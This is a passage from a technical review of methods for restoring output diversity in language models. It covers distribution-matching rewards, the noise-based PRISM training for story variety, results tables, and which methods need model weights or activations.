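Here $q(x_i)$ is the outcome's target probability, and $\hat{p}_{-i}(x_i)$ is its share of the other draws. Suppose a coin should land heads 20% of the time, but the model answers "heads" in six of 11 draws. For each "heads", five of the other ten draws are heads, so the reward is $2(0.2 - 0.5) = -0.6$. For each "tails", four of the other ten are tails, so the reward is $2(0.8 - 0.4) = 0.8$. Training therefore makes "heads" less likely until its frequency approaches 20%.

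For the coin that should land heads 0.5% of the time, training reduced the model's probability of heads from 67.8% to 4.1%. On 100 distributions from families not used in training, the median error fell by 35%, to 0.38, which is still large. That reduction was nearly three times the one from verbalized sampling and almost twice the one from tuning the temperature. The training took one to three hours on a GPU and largely preserved the model's other abilities.

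### Building in a source of variation

No one knows the correct probability of each possible bedtime story, so training for creative writing needs another source of variety. One option is to supply many different answers to each prompt, as Skobelev and colleagues did with survey data.

Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *PRISM*, applied a similar idea to stories and added a source of randomness. For each of 10,000 prompts, they collected stories from several models and selected a set with different content. During training, they added new random noise to the vectors for special tokens in the prompt each time it appeared. The same prompt was therefore paired with different stories and different noise, so the model could learn to vary its story with the noise.

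When the trained model runs, a program adds new noise for each call while the prompt's words stay the same. Like a soft prompt, the noise consists of numbers that a chat app's user can't enter.

The table gives results for story prompts that Xu and colleagues kept out of training. Judge models scored quality out of 100.

| | Qwen 7B: diversity | Qwen 7B: quality | Llama 8B: diversity | Llama 8B: quality |
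|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary sampling | 30.2 | 36.1 | 29.9 | 36.0 |
| Verbalized sampling | 42.1 | 42.3 | 40.7 | 40.4 |
| Trained on varied stories, no noise | 40.1 | 41.8 | 38.4 | 44.3 |
| PRISM with noise switched off in use | 37.7 | 45.4 | 36.0 | 46.6 |
| PRISM | 41.4 | 51.0 | 39.6 | 48.8 |

Verbalized sampling needs no training and gave slightly more variety than PRISM, but its stories scored 8 to 9 points lower for quality. Part of PRISM's lead in quality probably comes from extra training in story writing, since ordinary fine-tuning also raised quality by 6 to 8 points.

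The varied stories produced most of the extra diversity even without noise. Noise during training and use added little more diversity but raised quality by 4 to 9 points, which is odd if the noise mainly serves to choose between stories.

GEM, a fine-tuning method designed to preserve variety, also came close to PRISM on diversity, with 42.3 for Qwen and 39.1 for Llama. Its quality scores were lower, at 44.6 and 46.1.

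### Who can use these methods?

Prompting needs only text access, while nearly all of these methods require the model's weights. The table also shows whether the gain remains when a user sends an ordinary request.

| Method | Access needed | Effect with an ordinary prompt | Largest model in the main tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Activation steering | Activations during every call | Lasts while a program adds the vector | 14 billion weights |
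| Mixing models | Base and assistant weights, both running | Lasts while both models run | 8 billion, with one check at 70 billion |
| Layer restoration | Both sets of weights, once | Permanent | 9 billion |
| Training on known distributions | Weights that can be trained | Permanent | 27 billion |
| PRISM | Weights, plus noise during every call | Partly lost without the noise | 8 billion |

Usually only the provider of a commercial model can make these changes. A developer might be able to train the model on sampled numbers or varied stories through the provider's fine-tuning service, because this requires only example replies. The other methods need access to activations, token probabilities or base weights, which leading providers rarely offer for their newest models.

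A request for several answers has an effect only when it is in the prompt. A developer can put it in the system prompt, but without it, a user who sends an ordinary request gets the default answer. After layer restoration or training, the model samples its answer to the same ordinary request from a wider distribution.

It is unclear whether the advantage over prompting would hold for the largest models. On Llama 3.1 70B, 15% of BACo's output fell in the least similar range, compared with 8% for min-p at equal quality, so at least that method works on a larger model. But most of the comparisons above used models with 9 billion weights or fewer, and verbalized sampling gave bigger gains on the more capable models in Zhang and colleagues' tests. A larger model might gain more from a good prompt, leaving less to recover through its weights.
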